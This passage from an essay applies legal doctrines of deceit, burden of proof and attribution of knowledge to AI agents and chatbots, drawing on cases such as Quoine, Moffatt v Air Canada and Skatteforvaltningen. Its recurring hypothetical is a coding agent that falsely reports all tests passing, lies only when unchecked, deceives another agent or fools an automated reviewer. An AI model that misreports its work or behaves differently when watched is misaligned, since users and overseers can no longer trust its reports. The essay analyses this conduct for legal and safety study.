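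A company should also describe a precautionary pause accurately. If it announces that it stopped an agent for lying when the probability that the agent lied is 14%, it claims more confidence than it has. The distinction between a precaution and a finding of deception matters under California's SB 53, which sets no standard of proof for reporting deceptive techniques. A report burdens a developer much less than a penalty or a public finding does, so there is a good case for requiring reports on weaker evidence.

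### When the developer holds the evidence

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence falls short. The accuser normally bears it, which is hard on someone who lacks access to the evidence. The programmer in the billing case might have only the agent's final message, while the developer has the model's weights, the records of similar runs and perhaps the agent's reasoning.

The ICJ faced this problem in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case. Three years earlier, two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors had died. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines, but claimed that Albania must at least have known about them. The judges held that control of the waters did not by itself prove knowledge or shift the burden of proof to Albania. But a state that controls a territory also controls most of the evidence there, so the victim may rely more freely on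 inferences of fact, provided they leave no room for reasonable doubt.

The judges in *Corfu Channel* drew their inferences from evidence that Britain could obtain. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and naval experts who visited the coast concluded that lookouts should have noticed anyone laying mines. The judges decided that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships.

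In the Myanmar case, the court again allowed "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact" because Myanmar controlled relevant evidence, had kept investigators out or had failed to carry out its own investigations. Aceris Law notes that this did not require Myanmar to disprove genocide. Akin's lawyers describe it as a way of drawing reasonable inferences from gaps in the evidence that Myanmar's conduct had helped create.

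Courts can also draw an adverse inference, the conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that destroyed or withheld it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to give them back. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should assume it had held the finest stones that would fit. The American rule for lost electronic records, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), is narrower. It lets a judge tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the party responsible intended to deprive the other side of them. Companies usually explain missing AI logs by saying that they delete all logs after 30 days, which would often defeat the inference.

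An adverse inference is also less informative about a model than about its developer. The goldsmith knew what the stones looked like, but a developer that refuses to release an agent's reasoning may not have read it, and may be protecting trade secrets. If developers withhold such records just as often when their agents are innocent, the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the agent deceived anyone. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the judges drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal alone. The inference is much stronger if the developer examined the records before deciding to withhold them.

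Lawmakers could instead require the developer to show reasonable grounds for its innocent explanation, just as the Misrepresentation Act 1967 requires a person who made a false statement to show reasonable grounds for believing it. The developer is usually the only party that can run the agent again with one circumstance changed. Without such a duty, the developer might benefit from keeping no records and running no tests, since this would leave the accuser without evidence.

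The main objection is that this would penalise honest uncertainty. A careful developer may investigate for weeks and still be unable to say whether its agent misread the log or wrote the customary line without checking. If developers lose the case by admitting they don't know, they have a reason to choose one innocent explanation and defend it with more confidence than they have. Small companies, which can't afford many experiments, would lose more often than large ones. In *Therasense*, the court refused to put patent owners in a similar position. It held that an owner need not offer any good-faith explanation until the accuser has produced enough evidence of intent, and that the lack of an explanation doesn't prove intent to deceive.

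A narrower duty would meet most of this objection. Once the accuser showed that the report was false and that a copy of the agent gave the right number when asked, the developer would have to hand over the records it should have kept, let an independent investigator run the model, and disclose the results of its own tests. A developer that did all this could admit that it did not know the cause, and the accuser would still have to prove deceit. A developer that destroyed the records or refused access could face a penalty for doing so, and might have to keep the agent out of service until someone tested it, even if no one had found that the agent lied.

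## Whose knowledge counts: the model, its makers or a group of agents

When a company's chatbot or coding agent tells a customer something false, the correct information may be elsewhere in the company, such as in another program's files, an engineer's test results or a complaint that a support clerk read. A claimant suing for deceit has to connect that information to the false statement. Lawyers do this through rules of attribution, which treat one actor's conduct or knowledge as another's. Judges developed these rules mainly for employees and companies, and have only recently begun to apply them to software.

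### A sale at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades that two programs made while nobody was watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the buy and sell orders there, which left few orders on the exchange. Six days later, the exchange's software checked the accounts of two customers who were trading with borrowed Ethereum. Because there were so few orders, the customers seemed unable to repay, so the software bought Ethereum for them at the best price available.

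That price came from a program belonging to the trading company B2C2. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed the program to set prices based on other orders on the exchange. He had also given it a fallback price so that it could keep running if there were too few orders. The fallback was 10 bitcoins for one unit of Ethereum, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoins. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 units of Ethereum. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

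Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which can release a party from a contract if the other side knew that the party was mistaken about the terms. Like deceit, the doctrine depends on knowledge, but no person on either side knew about the trades when the programs made them.

Four of the five judges looked instead at what Boonen had known. His program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, and could do only what he had programmed it to do. The judges therefore asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had not. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to protect his company, thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it, and never considered customers who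 trade with borrowed money.

The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. That holding was enough on its own to defeat the main version of Quoine's defence, so the decision did not rest only on Boonen's state of mind.

The relevant period ran from the programming until the trades. If Boonen had learned of the fault in the exchange during that time and left his program running to profit from it, his knowledge would have counted. He emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" only on the morning after the trades.

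Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He objected that the majority's test could be met only if the programmer had foreseen the particular breakdown or believed that every possible trade at that price must be a mistake. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if he had known the circumstances of the trades. Mance concluded that any such trader would have recognised a fundamental error, as Boonen did the next morning, so he would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority considered this imagined trader artificial, because both sides had chosen to trade without a human checking each contract.

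Mance's test would not work for deceit, though it is attractive as a way of returning a windfall. He compared it to the civil wrong of dishonest assistance. There, a court first establishes what the defendant actually knew, then judges his honesty by an objective standard. Mance's test skips the first step, because the court imagines what the defendant knew. In the SuperValu case, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let defendants rely on a belief that somebody else might have held. It would be just as odd to find someone guilty of lying because of facts he didn't know but would have recognised as important if told.

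### Behaviour that nobody programmed

The majority's method would work well for a simple reporting script. If a contractor writes a script that prints "all tests pass" whatever the log contains, the sentence appears because he put it there, and a court can ask him why. Prosecutors relied on evidence of this kind against Michael Coscia, whose trading program followed rules he had requested.

A language model's developers choose the training text and the rewards, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the model's weights, so no programmer writes a line of code for a particular output. The Singapore Court of Appeal asked of any programmed output, "why was this done?", but if a trained model gives a false report, there may be nobody who can answer that question.

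Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argued that many machine-learning systems are black boxes even to the people who build them. Legal tests of intent usually depend on what someone foresaw or why they acted, so they may fail when nobody can explain or predict what a system does. Bathaee proposed a sliding scale, on which courts would relax the requirement of intent when people let an opaque system operate with little supervision. He opposed replacing the tests with strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm regardless of fault, because he thought this would discourage innovation and keep new companies out of the market.

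The trial judge in *Quoine* had also written that the law would have to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

Whether a program is deterministic is a poor test of when the programmer's knowledge matters. A language model with random sampling switched off will, in principle, always give the same answer to the same input. That makes it deterministic in the first sense the judges used, although its developers have not specified what it will say. Boonen's state of mind was relevant because he had chosen the price, and the program's consistency mattered mainly because it made that choice easy to trace.

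Part of the majority's approach could still apply to trained models. The judges said that programmers need not foresee the particular mistake, and that knowing about a type of mistake could be enough. Suppose a developer's trials show that its coding agent reports success on a third of the logs that contain failures. Its managers release the agent anyway, because customers give higher ratings to cheerful reports. The managers have never heard of the billing company or its nine failed tests, but they know what kind of falsehood customers will receive and have decided to profit from it. An engineer who designed the agent's rewards without suspecting this effect would be much less culpable.

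Sometimes the user's knowledge matters more than the developer's. The trial judge in *Quoine* contrasted trading software with a kitchen blender, where the relevant knowledge is held by the person who puts in the ingredients and makes it work. A language model can resemble the blender. If a contractor knows that nine tests failed but instructs an agent to tell a client that they all passed, the contractor has supplied both the knowledge and the purpose, regardless of who trained the model.

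### Adding together what employees know

Companies posed a similar problem long before AI, because they divide work among people who each know only part of what is going on. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from the same bank branch. Each time, he handed a teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the bank's conviction for wilfully failing to report the withdrawals.

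The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would allow a jury to convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their employees and should not escape responsibility just because no single employee had all of it.

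Convicting the bank required proof of wilfulness as well as its employees' combined knowledge. The jury had to find either that an employee had acted wilfully or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. There was evidence for both. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable but once deliberately filed no report because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker. The jury acquitted Murphy of aiding the offence, but the appeals court still considered her conduct as evidence against the bank.

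The decision therefore supports combining pieces of information, but it does not show that several innocent states of mind can add up to a guilty one.

### When no individual intends to deceive

In *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc* (2008), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit considered whether a company could have scienter if none of its employees did. The case had returned to the federal appeals court after the Supreme Court's decision on competing inferences in securities fraud.

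Posner imagined a clerk who accidentally overstates a company's earnings. Managers pass the figure up in good faith, and the chief executive announces it. The executive may have been careless not to notice the error, but the company has not committed fraud. A finding of fraud would attribute to the company a state of mind that none of its employees had. A court should look at the state of mind of the people who made or approved the statement, or who supplied information for it.

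Posner then supposed that the employee had lied to his superiors to hide that he was embezzling. The company's announcement would contain a deliberate falsehood, but the company would still not be guilty of fraud, because the employee was not trying to further its goals. An earlier decision from another court implied that the company would be liable if the employee had supplied the false figure to help it, but Posner did not need to decide that point.

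A claimant can sometimes prove a company's scienter without naming the person who had it. If General Motors announced it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, someone senior enough to approve the announcement would have known it was false. Posner thought the allegations against Tellabs were similar. The company had said its main product was "still going strong" when its largest customer had halved its orders, and it had described the replacement as available although it shipped none during the period in question. He found it very hard to believe that none of the senior managers involved had known, so the lawsuit could proceed.

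The two courts disagree less than they seem to, partly because they considered different wrongs. A reporting duty falls on the bank as an organisation, which can be expected to bring its information together. Alleging fraud means alleging that somebody was dishonest. Even in the bank's case, the jury had to find wilfulness as well as combined knowledge.

### Two agents and one report

Suppose the billing software's operator now divides the repair between two agents. The first runs the tests and logs nine failures. The second, which never receives the log, tells the client that all 214 tests pass.

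If a court treated the agents like employees, it could use the reasoning in *Bank of New England* to hold that the operator knew about the failures. It would still need evidence of wilfulness, for instance that the operator had received several complaints about such reports and done nothing to connect the two agents. Under *Makor*, a court would not find scienter on these facts, because the second agent resembles the executive who repeats a figure in good faith, and the first has not made a false statement to anyone.

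The result could change if the first agent had sent the second a message saying "all tests passed", and an investigator showed that the first agent internally represented the message as false and sent it to get the repair accepted. The second agent would then be an innocent messenger. The first would be like the employee who supplies false information to help his company, since the operator gets paid when the client accepts the work. If the first agent instead falsified the result only to earn a higher score on an internal test, harming the operator, it would be more like the embezzler, and it would be harder to justify attributing its purpose to the operator. In either case, an investigator might conclude that the first agent had deceived the second.

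A third possibility is that a manager arranged the system so that news of failures would never reach the agent that writes to clients. The manager's own knowledge and purpose could then establish deceit without combining what several agents knew. An investigator should look for this early, since it is a simple way for a company to keep its reporting agent innocent.

Tracing information between agents can be easier than tracing it between employees. If the operator kept the messages, an investigator can see what the second agent received, then run a copy of that agent with the missing log added. If the copy reports nine failures, the original error probably came from the hand-over. If it still reports success, the missing log doesn't explain the error on its own.

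Whether the agents are copies of the same model makes little difference. Copies share whatever the model learned in training, but the second agent has no access to a test log that appears only in the first agent's context. An investigator who reasoned that "the model" knew about the failures would be combining two separate contexts, much as the jury in the bank's case combined the knowledge of its tellers.

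Posner's General Motors example is also less useful for a group of agents, because his inference depends on a knowledgeable person having approved the announcement. The group may send out an absurd figure without any person or agent comparing it with the facts, so even a very large error may not show that any of them internally represented the truth.

### Liability without a liar

A customer who has lost money often doesn't need to prove whose knowledge counts. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests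 after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied for a refund and was turned down.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that it was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

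Rivers attributed the chatbot's statement to Air Canada, but he did not have to attribute knowledge or intent to anyone, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Deceit would have been much harder to prove. Some employees presumably knew the refund policy, but nothing in the decision suggests that any of them knew the chatbot was misstating it when Moffatt bought the tickets. Combining the employees' knowledge with the chatbot's words would have meant finding fraud without a dishonest person, an approach Posner rejected.

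The Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in January 2026, also without deciding whether anyone had lied. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes how a user named Liang asked a chatbot about universities for a sibling's application. The chatbot gave the wrong location for a main campus, insisted that it was right, offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in that court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*. The provider replied that the promise was not its own declaration of intent and that it had met its duty of care.

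The court dismissed the claim. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the court treated the chatbot's output as a service rather than a product, so a user must prove fault and harm. Neither side appealed. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the Chinese approach as strict on illegal content but pragmatic about accuracy.

Liang's case may have ended differently from Moffatt's because Air Canada's chatbot was answering questions about the airline's own rules, which the airline could have checked in advance. A general chatbot may be asked about any campus in the country, and its provider can't check every answer. The promise of 100,000 yuan also differs from the trades in *Quoine*, which bound both sides although no person had approved them. Those traders had agreed to make contracts through their programs, but the Hangzhou provider had not offered to make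 bets through its chatbot.

### What a complaint changes

Defamation law, which protects people from false statements that damage their reputations, has produced the most direct arguments about what AI developers know. In the United States, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This standard is close to scienter in fraud, but it does not require intent to deceive.

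In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist soon established that this was untrue and did not publish it. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned that ChatGPT could be wrong. Walters argued that OpenAI had shown actual malice by releasing ChatGPT knowing that it made mistakes. The judge held that knowing a mistake is possible falls far short of being aware that a particular statement is probably false.

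Walters had not asked OpenAI for a correction before he sued, so the decision does not resolve what happens when a developer has received a specific complaint. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, raised that question when he sued Meta in April 2025. He alleged that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the U.S. Capitol, and that it kept making false claims about him months after he had told the company. Meta settled that August, and no court decided whether his notice had given the company knowledge. Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 with similar allegations about its chatbots.

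A complaint can't prove that a developer knew about a false answer before the complaint arrived, but it may give the developer notice before the model repeats that answer. Because the model produces each answer afresh, what the developer knew has to be asked again for each repetition. The Singapore Court of Appeal allowed for later notice by counting anything a programmer learns while the program is still running. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt that the airline's chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem. If the chatbot had kept giving later customers the same answer for another year, it would have been much harder to call this mere carelessness.

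The complaint also has to reach the right person. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that its staff could have found by checking its own files. The U.S. Supreme Court held that accurate reports in the files did not prove actual malice, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have that state of mind themselves. That holding is closer to *Makor* than to *Bank of New England*. A developer could therefore argue that a complaint in its support inbox is no evidence of the state of mind of the managers who decide whether to keep a model in service. The argument would fail if the managers had told support staff not to pass complaints on, since that would be evidence of deliberate ignorance.

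Even a manager who reads every complaint may not know that a particular statement is false. Suppose the coding agent writes 1,000 reports a week. In 950 cases all the tests have passed, and it says so. In the other 50 some tests have failed, but it still reports success in 30 of them. About 3% of its 980 reports of success are false, so the manager could truthfully say that any given report was probably accurate. But when the log contains a failure, 60% of the reports are false. If the developer's software can recognise such logs, the manager can tell which reports are likely to be wrong before customers receive them.

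Under the reasoning in *Walters*, the 3% figure would probably not show awareness that a particular report was false, but the 60% figure might, if the manager knew that logs with failures were coming in and did nothing. The Seventh Circuit wrote that a person who knows facts that put him on notice of a risk "cannot ignore the facts and plead ignorance of the risk". The cost and difficulty of a remedy would still matter. Blocking a known falsehood about one named person is usually easier than stopping an agent from misreading thousands of different logs, and a developer working on a difficult repair is not indifferent to the problem.

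In some areas of law, a claimant has to prove less than in deceit. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) describes a Chinese copyright case about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, in which users of an AI platform had trained image models that infringed the copyright. In December 2024, an appeals court in Hangzhou found that the platform should have known about the infringement (constructive knowledge) and had failed to take effective measures, and ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan. Constructive knowledge would not establish deceit, but a legislature could adopt it as the standard for developers that don't correct a reported fault.

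If the managers know about the 30 false reports and still advertise that customers never need to check the agent's work, a claimant can sue over the advertisement instead, without attributing the agent's words or internal states to anyone.

Notifying the developer does not automatically affect the model. A customer's email complaint to the developer changes neither the agent's weights nor the text in its context, so it is not evidence that the agent represented its next report as false. If the developer responds by adding a warning to the agent's instructions, such as "you have been reporting failed tests as passed", the agent has that information too. For any later false report, an investigator would then have to examine both what the developer knew and what the agent did with the warning.

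## Which legal tests presuppose a human mind

Rules of attribution assume that somebody has a state of mind to attribute. Some legal scholars think an AI system has none and that courts should stop looking for intent in it. Others would keep the concept of intent but use it only to decide which people are responsible. Both approaches mainly address who should be liable for harm rather than why a model produced a false statement.

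### Judging the people behind the program

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. If liability depends on intent, a company could escape it by using a program for work that a person used to do. They would prevent this with objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the actor was thinking.

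Under their proposal, courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires a human to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

Ayres and Balkin think the main reason for asking what a defendant actually thought is to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man had some awareness that his online messages were threatening. Without that requirement, people unsure what the law forbids might keep quiet. A program has no political liberty and does not censor itself for fear of a lawsuit.

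A developer that had to pay for every careless falsehood its model produced about a politician might stop the model from discussing politicians, which would be a loss for users. Ayres and Balkin reply that defamation law doesn't protect a malicious speaker just because listeners want to hear him. That is true, but their proposal would also cover developers who were merely careless. A better reply is probably that makers of other products already bear this kind of cost.

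When the coding agent in the billing case writes "all 214 tests pass", the programmer will foreseeably believe it. The presumption about foreseeable consequences would therefore treat that belief as intended, whether the agent was lying, had misread the log or had produced an unlikely sentence by chance. That may be acceptable for deciding who pays for the wrong invoices, but it would not help the developer find what to repair.

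### Five factors for attributing intent

Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has never depended only on a person's inner state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the court made a man go through with the sale of his farm, although he claimed he had agreed to it as a joke, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without making the system a legal person. Responsibility would remain with the system's developers, the companies that deploy it and its users.

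They propose five factors for deciding when to do this. The table applies each factor to two versions of the coding agent, one that lied about the tests and one that misread the log.

| Factor | What favours attributing intent | The lying agent and the mistaken one |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chooses its own methods under a broad instruction | Both chose how to repair the software and what to report |
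| Goal persistence | It adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing its objective | Both may have tried many repairs before reporting |
| Inducement of reliance | Its designers made it seem trustworthy or sympathetic | Both are the same product with the same manner |
| Opacity | Nobody, including its designers, can reconstruct why it acted | The cause may be equally obscure in both |
| Deployment context | The stakes are high or the users are vulnerable | Both work for the same company |

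None of the five factors separates the lie from the error. Goal persistence comes closest, but in the experiment Gervais and Nay used to support it, the agents persisted without deceiving anyone. Persistence would be more revealing if the programmer doubted the report and the agent invented a second false account to convince her. But the evidence would then be the agent's response to her doubts, which is not one of the factors.

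Opacity makes more sense as a way of allocating the burden of proof than as evidence of intent, because treating it as evidence would strengthen the case for intent as people understood less about what happened. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts might draw adverse inferences against a company that controls a system and can't explain its behaviour. They say the factors "do not establish intent metaphysically", so a developer would be wrong to read a ruling based on them as proof that its model had lied. They also say that a system might meet the threshold in tort but not in criminal law.

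### Oaths and punishment

Gervais and Nay reject attributing a guilty mind to an AI system in criminal law, because the system cannot be "punished, deterred, or shamed" and any fine would fall on the company behind it. Several rules of evidence also depend on fear or shame. Federal Rule of Evidence 603 requires an oath or affirmation "in a form designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience." The oath also exposes the witness to prosecution for perjury.

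A developer could write "you are under oath" in a model's instructions, and the model might then give fewer false reports. The developer would have to measure that effect on the particular model, as with any other instruction. Retraining is also not quite the same as punishment, because a threatened fine works only if a person expects it, while retraining changes a model's weights whether or not the model represents that it is coming.

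The rule on statements against interest also assumes a speaker with something to lose. American courts may admit what an absent person said if it was so damaging to their money, property or liberty that a reasonable person would have said it only if they believed it. A model has no money, property or liberty to lose, so its admissions do not gain credibility in this way.

### Demeanour

Jurors often watch how a witness behaves, but they can learn less from this than most people think. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids. Participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Speakers also seemed more deceptive when they had a strong motive to be believed, which is worrying for innocent defendants.

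A reader can't watch a language model's face but may still judge its answers by their tone, trusting a calm answer or distrusting an elaborate apology. Developers train models to write in a particular manner, so the tone is likely to reflect that training whether the answer is true or false. An investigator can therefore ignore tone and lose very little evidence.

### The test of dishonesty

In 2012 Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, won about £7.7 million at a London casino playing Punto Banco, a card game that normally depends on luck. He had noticed tiny differences in the pattern on the backs of the cards. His companion pretended to be superstitious and asked the croupier to turn certain cards round, so that Ivey could recognise the valuable ones later. The casino refused to pay him, and he sued. The trial judge accepted that Ivey sincerely thought this was not cheating.

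In *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that Ivey had cheated and restated the English test of dishonesty. As in civil claims for dishonest assistance, a court first establishes what the defendant knew or believed, then asks whether his conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. Before *Ivey*, prosecutors also had to show that the defendant realised ordinary people would consider his conduct dishonest.

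Dishonesty in this sense is not a separate element of deceit, but it is an element of the English crime of fraud by false representation. Judges made the test easier to apply to software when they dropped the requirement that defendants realise ordinary people would consider their conduct dishonest, since an investigator no longer has to look for anything like a guilty conscience. Evidence about the coding agent could address the first stage by showing whether the agent represented the nine failures.

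The second stage is harder, because the standards of ordinary decent people are meant for judging people. A jury could imagine a human contractor who knew about nine failures and reported none, and would surely call him dishonest. But it would still have to decide whether a program can be dishonest at all, and no experiment on the agent would answer that.

### A tax authority that nobody deceived

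The law of deceit also makes assumptions about the recipient, who must rely on the false statement. The Commercial Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025) concerns 4,170 invalid claims for refunds of Danish dividend tax. SKAT, the Danish tax authority, paid about 12.1 billion kroner (£1.4 billion) on them between 2012 and 2015. The claims arose from share trading devised mainly by Sanjay Shah, the founder of a London financial group.

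SKAT sued in London for deceit, among other claims. It argued that Sven Nielsen, the employee who processed the applications, had understood the documents to mean that the applicants had owned shares and received dividends after tax. The judge, Andrew Baker, found that Nielsen had given this no thought, because his job was to check that the figures were consistent and the right documents were there.

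That did not defeat SKAT's claim by itself. The judge accepted that a computer, or a clerk who works like one, can rely on a statement. Suppose software rejects any online form unless the applicant ticks a box to confirm a fact. If the designers required the tick because it would confirm that fact, the organisation has relied on the statement even though nobody read it. Mondaq's *High Court dismisses claim by Danish tax authority* describes a tension between such systems and legal doctrines that "presuppose interpersonal communication". The judge thought there was "no real conundrum", but his solution still requires a human mind when the system is designed, if not when the statement arrives.

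SKAT offered no evidence about why its system worked as it did. The judge found that SKAT knew the documents it required did not establish a right to a refund, even if they were entirely accurate. The claims in the case amounted to 75% of all the tax on the brewer Carlsberg's 2015 dividend, which the judge thought could not have happened if the process had included checking who owned the shares.

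According to the Commercial Court's *Press Summary* (2025), SKAT's controls were "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent", and most of the false statements it alleged had not been made to it. The judge did not believe Shah's evidence that he had thought the claims valid, and found him dishonest in various ways. But SKAT lost because the alleged falsehoods had not misled it. The judge added that a victim doesn't lose a fraud claim merely by failing to spot the fraud.

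The decision may not be final, because the Court of Appeal gave SKAT permission to appeal in January 2026, according to a note by the law firm Dechert (*Ctrl+Alt+Deceit*, 2026). The hearing is due to run from March 9 to 16, 2027 (B.T., *Nyt i Sanjay Shah-sagen*, 2026).

A Danish criminal court reached a different result, convicting Shah of fraud in December 2024 and sentencing him to 12 years in prison. His appeal opened on November 10, 2026, and he maintains that he only used a loophole, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Shah fastholder uskyld i plyndring af Danmarks statskasse* (2026). The English judge gave the conviction no weight because he had to decide SKAT's claims under English law on the evidence presented in the English trial.

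His reasoning would cover a company whose software releases any repair whose report contains the words "all tests pass". Whoever wrote that rule presumably chose those words because they would mean the tests had passed. If an agent wrote them falsely, the company could have relied on them even though no person saw the report.

The outcome is less clear if a trained model approved the repairs, because nobody may have decided which statements it should require. Dechert warns that companies that can't explain how their systems work will struggle to prove that a false statement deceived them. An engineer could delete the sentence about the tests and check whether the model still approved the repair. If it didn't, that would be good evidence that the sentence mattered, but a court might also want proof that someone had designed the model to depend on it. The developer of the coding agent has no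 reason to wait for that proof, since an agent that can fool an automated reviewer is a problem whether or not the reviewer's approval counts as reliance in law.

### Rules that do not require intent

Some laws against deception do not require proof of intent. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. A developer could break this rule by advertising that customers never need to check its AI agent's reports, even if every manager believed the advertisement.

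State of mind matters again when the commission seeks certain penalties. A company that violates a commission rule on deceptive practices owes civil penalties only if it actually knew that its conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or if the circumstances fairly implied that it knew. Congress evidently thought that punishing a misleading practice should require more proof than stopping it.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits certain AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must impair their ability to make an informed decision, and must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a regulator need not prove that anyone aimed to distort behaviour. However, the article refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and it isn't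 clear whether "purposefully" also applies to "deceptive". If it does, a regulator would still have to show that a deceptive technique was in some way purposeful.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a test based entirely on the recipient. A statement is deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe with all the relevant information and enough time to think. The agent that truthfully reports "205 tests pass" but omits the nine failures would count as deceptive, because the programmer would change her mind on reading the log. So would an agent that honestly misread the log. Tarsney accepts this because he wants to protect people from misleading systems "regardless of what's going on inside".

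Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, would likewise ask how a reasonable person could have understood a model's words, instead of looking for hidden intent. She also recommends studying what kinds of mistakes models make as well as how many, since people can plan for a mistake that a reasonable person might make. This advice is useful for errors, but a competent lie would often look like a reasonable mistake.

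### Intent as a prediction

A developer deciding whether to keep using a model wants to know whether and in what situations it will make more false statements, and whether a correction will work. Tarsney concedes in a note that a system that intends to deceive might mislead people in a wider range of circumstances than one that doesn't. That is a reason to investigate intent even if nobody wants to blame the model.

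Suppose the coding agent gives 30 false reports in every 1,000. The developer makes the logs clearer, has staff check one report in ten, and notifies the agent when its report is one of those being checked. If the false reports came from misreading the logs, the rate might fall to 3 in 1,000 in both checked and unchecked reports. If the agent was lying to get its work accepted, the rate might fall to zero in checked reports and stay at 30 in 1,000 in the rest.

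Staff who saw only the checked reports would probably think the problem was solved in both cases. The hypothesis that the agent was lying gives the developer a reason to check some reports without notice. It also predicts that clearer logs won't help much, and that harsher penalties might teach the agent to conceal its lies better. These predictions require only that the agent's reports depend on what the reader can find out, not that the agent is conscious or deserves punishment.

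The law has long treated animals in a similar way. Gervais and Nay point out that animals act purposefully, yet courts hold their owners and keepers responsible, for example when an animal has a known dangerous tendency. People can also restrain a dangerous animal without first deciding that it is morally at fault.

Courts are much more reluctant than AI developers to predict behavior from past conduct. Federal Rule of Evidence 404(b) generally prevents a prosecutor from using a defendant's earlier frauds to argue that he is the kind of person who commits fraud, though evidence of those frauds may be admissible to prove intent or rule out a mistake. One reason for the rule is that jurors might punish him for his past. A developer has no such reason to ignore a model's record and needs to know its general tendencies.

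Measuring how often false reports occur, without considering intent, would be enough only if the developer could test every situation in which customers will use the agent. Because it can't, it needs an explanation that covers the untested situations. But intent may be a poor guide to these. People who lie to an auditor may well lie to a customer too, whereas a model's behavior can depend heavily on small details of its instructions. A developer that finds deception in test reports should therefore test for deception elsewhere rather than assume it.

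An AI system's mistakes can be more dangerous than its deception. Deleting one sentence from its instructions may stop some lies, but a tendency to misread long logs might cause more harm and take months to fix.

### The moral charge of the word "deceit"

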